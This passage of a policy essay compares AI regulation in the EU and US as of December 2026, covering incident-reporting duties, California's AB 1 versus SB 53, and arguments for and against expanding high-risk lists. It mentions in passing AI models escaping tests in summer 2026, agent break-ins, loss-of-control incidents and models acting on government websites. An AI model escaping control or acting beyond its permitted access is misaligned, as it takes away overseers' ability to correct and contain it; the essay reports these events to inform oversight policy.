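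For AI, the family approach would mean wider entries, such as "systems that decide who may rent a home or obtain insurance" where the list now names only life and health insurance. Wider entries would also cover some harmless software. A full general clause looks more suitable for frontier developers than it was for drug sellers, because frontier developers are few, have lawyers, and can ask the regulator what the clause means. The market for deepfake tools is more like the drug market, with many small and often anonymous suppliers. The EU's new ban on tools for sexualised images may therefore work roughly as Britain's drug ban did, by shutting down the visible sellers while people keep using models they have already downloaded.

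Drug makers changed their molecules to escape the list, whereas most AI products moved beyond the EU's list without their makers trying to avoid it. Legislators updating an AI list are mostly responding to new products, and only occasionally to deliberate evasion, so temporary powers could work better for AI than they did for drugs.

### Collecting reports beyond the developer

Most reporting duties in these laws fall on whoever built the model or system, although the AI Act also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to report any serious incident they identify. Matias and Zhang argue that reports from developers are not enough, because the developer of an open-weight model can't see what happens on other people's computers. They want reports from the whole deployment supply chain, which presumably includes companies that host models, build agents on them or use them in their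 business. They also ask for infrastructure that makes reporting easy, common standards for reports and their analysis, and strong rules on conflicts of interest.

The break-ins support them to some extent, since Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI did. A victim usually has good reason to report an attack and can do so without knowing whose agent was responsible. The need may grow as agents spread. Matias and Zhang note that Meta's Muse, an agent system released in September, quickly reached more than four million users.

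The objection to a reporting duty on everyone is that it is difficult to enforce and expensive for small firms, which may not know which model is inside the software they buy. Several companies could also report the same event in different words, so that the regulator counts it three or four times. Dixon and Frase's earlier paper, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, partly answers this objection by proposing to combine mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public. Large companies would then have to report, while a clinic or an online shop could choose to. This would still under-record incidents at small firms, but it would probably record more of them than the current laws do.

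### The state of reform in December 2026

California is moving fastest. In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024. The recommendations, which followed on 18 November, call for baseline standards set by the state instead of by companies, independent testing from training onwards, wider incident reports and the authority to order an emergency shutdown. They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office.

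On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would rewrite SB 53. The comparison below draws on her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) and, for the compute threshold, on Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*.

| | SB 53, in force | AB 1, proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Heaviest duties fall on developers with | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $100 million a year in spending on frontier AI research and development |
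| Usual deadline for reports | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
| Escapes like those of summer 2026 | Not reportable, by the state's reading | Reportable |
| Outside scrutiny | No audits | Evaluators assigned by the state work inside large developers |
| Emergency orders | No | Yes |

The lower threshold would keep models with a new ability covered by the law for about 27 months longer, if training keeps getting more efficient at the recent pace. It would also cover many models that are no longer close to the frontier. Even the lower threshold is far above what an image generator needs, so the bill would do little about deepfakes.

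Mowshowitz, who supports AB 1, expects critics to call it regulatory capture that favours the big laboratories, but argues that it would put those laboratories at a disadvantage. Other bills introduced the same day go much further. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that a developer can use for AI research, and SB 11 would impose a moratorium.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026), SB 315 is the only US law that requires AI laboratories to have their safety practices independently audited. California has recently passed laws on independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors, which could make it easier to introduce a similar requirement there. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three states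 for the American Enterprise Institute, finds that all of them rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey considers mandated transparency the right starting point when technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

The federal government has mostly made demands without penalties. In October, after Anthropic disclosed what its models had done on government websites, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) notes that the statement called this an obligation but included no way to enforce it. The task force then put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. NIST's guidance, which defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk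 of a control incident, is voluntary. According to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026), a presidential memo in December gives agencies 12 months to encourage companies to share information about cyber threats by easing their liability. This is a kind of safe harbour, though it applies to cyber threats in general.

Congress has several draft AI laws. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days in an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counts four triggers for a critical safety incident in the bill, three of which require no harm. The essay also criticizes the bill for letting the government act only on large events, however much it learns about small ones. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its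 oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would create reporting requirements for the Defense Department's large AI contractors.

In the EU, the quickest change would be for the Commission to explain in its guidelines on serious incidents how developers should treat an escape from a test. But guidelines can't remove the Act's condition that harm has occurred, so requiring developers to report near misses would mean amending the Act.

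### The case for leaving the lists alone

Providers of hiring software in the EU have already had to plan for one starting date and then another. If legislators also changed the list of uses after each scandal, providers could not know which of their products would count as high-risk by December 2027, and smaller firms might leave the market. Most member states wanted to see how the rules work before changing them. Experience with the drug laws supports this caution, because their broadest clauses led to years of dispute about what they covered.

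American opponents go further and object to the laws themselves. The R Street Institute includes both Colorado's law against AI bias and New York's RAISE Act in its "AI Terrible Ten". An executive order of December 2025 threatened to withhold federal funds from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. Dunne credits the order with narrowing or reversing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but it didn't stop the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. In the United States, then, a law based on how AI is used has proved more politically vulnerable than laws based on compute.

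The argument from certainty is strong against new entries on a list but much weaker against new reporting duties. A mistaken entry in Annex III would make every provider of that kind of product test and document its systems, and the entry would be hard to remove. A mistaken reporting category would create some unnecessary paperwork for companies, and the reports would show that the category was useless. Singer and colleagues describe a choice between entrenching ineffective rules and leaving people exposed while evidence accumulates. Reporting duties make that choice easier because they produce the evidence.

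Lawmakers risk legislating from headlines in both cases. According to Bauer-Kahan's summary, AB 1 expands reporting to include the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026, much as the European Parliament added exam monitoring to the high-risk list after students had complained about it. Both changes address real harms and will look far-sighted to anyone who scores them against old incidents. But if the next serious incident comes from an agent that somebody built on a downloaded model, AB 1 would probably require the model's developer to report an incident it had no way of seeing.
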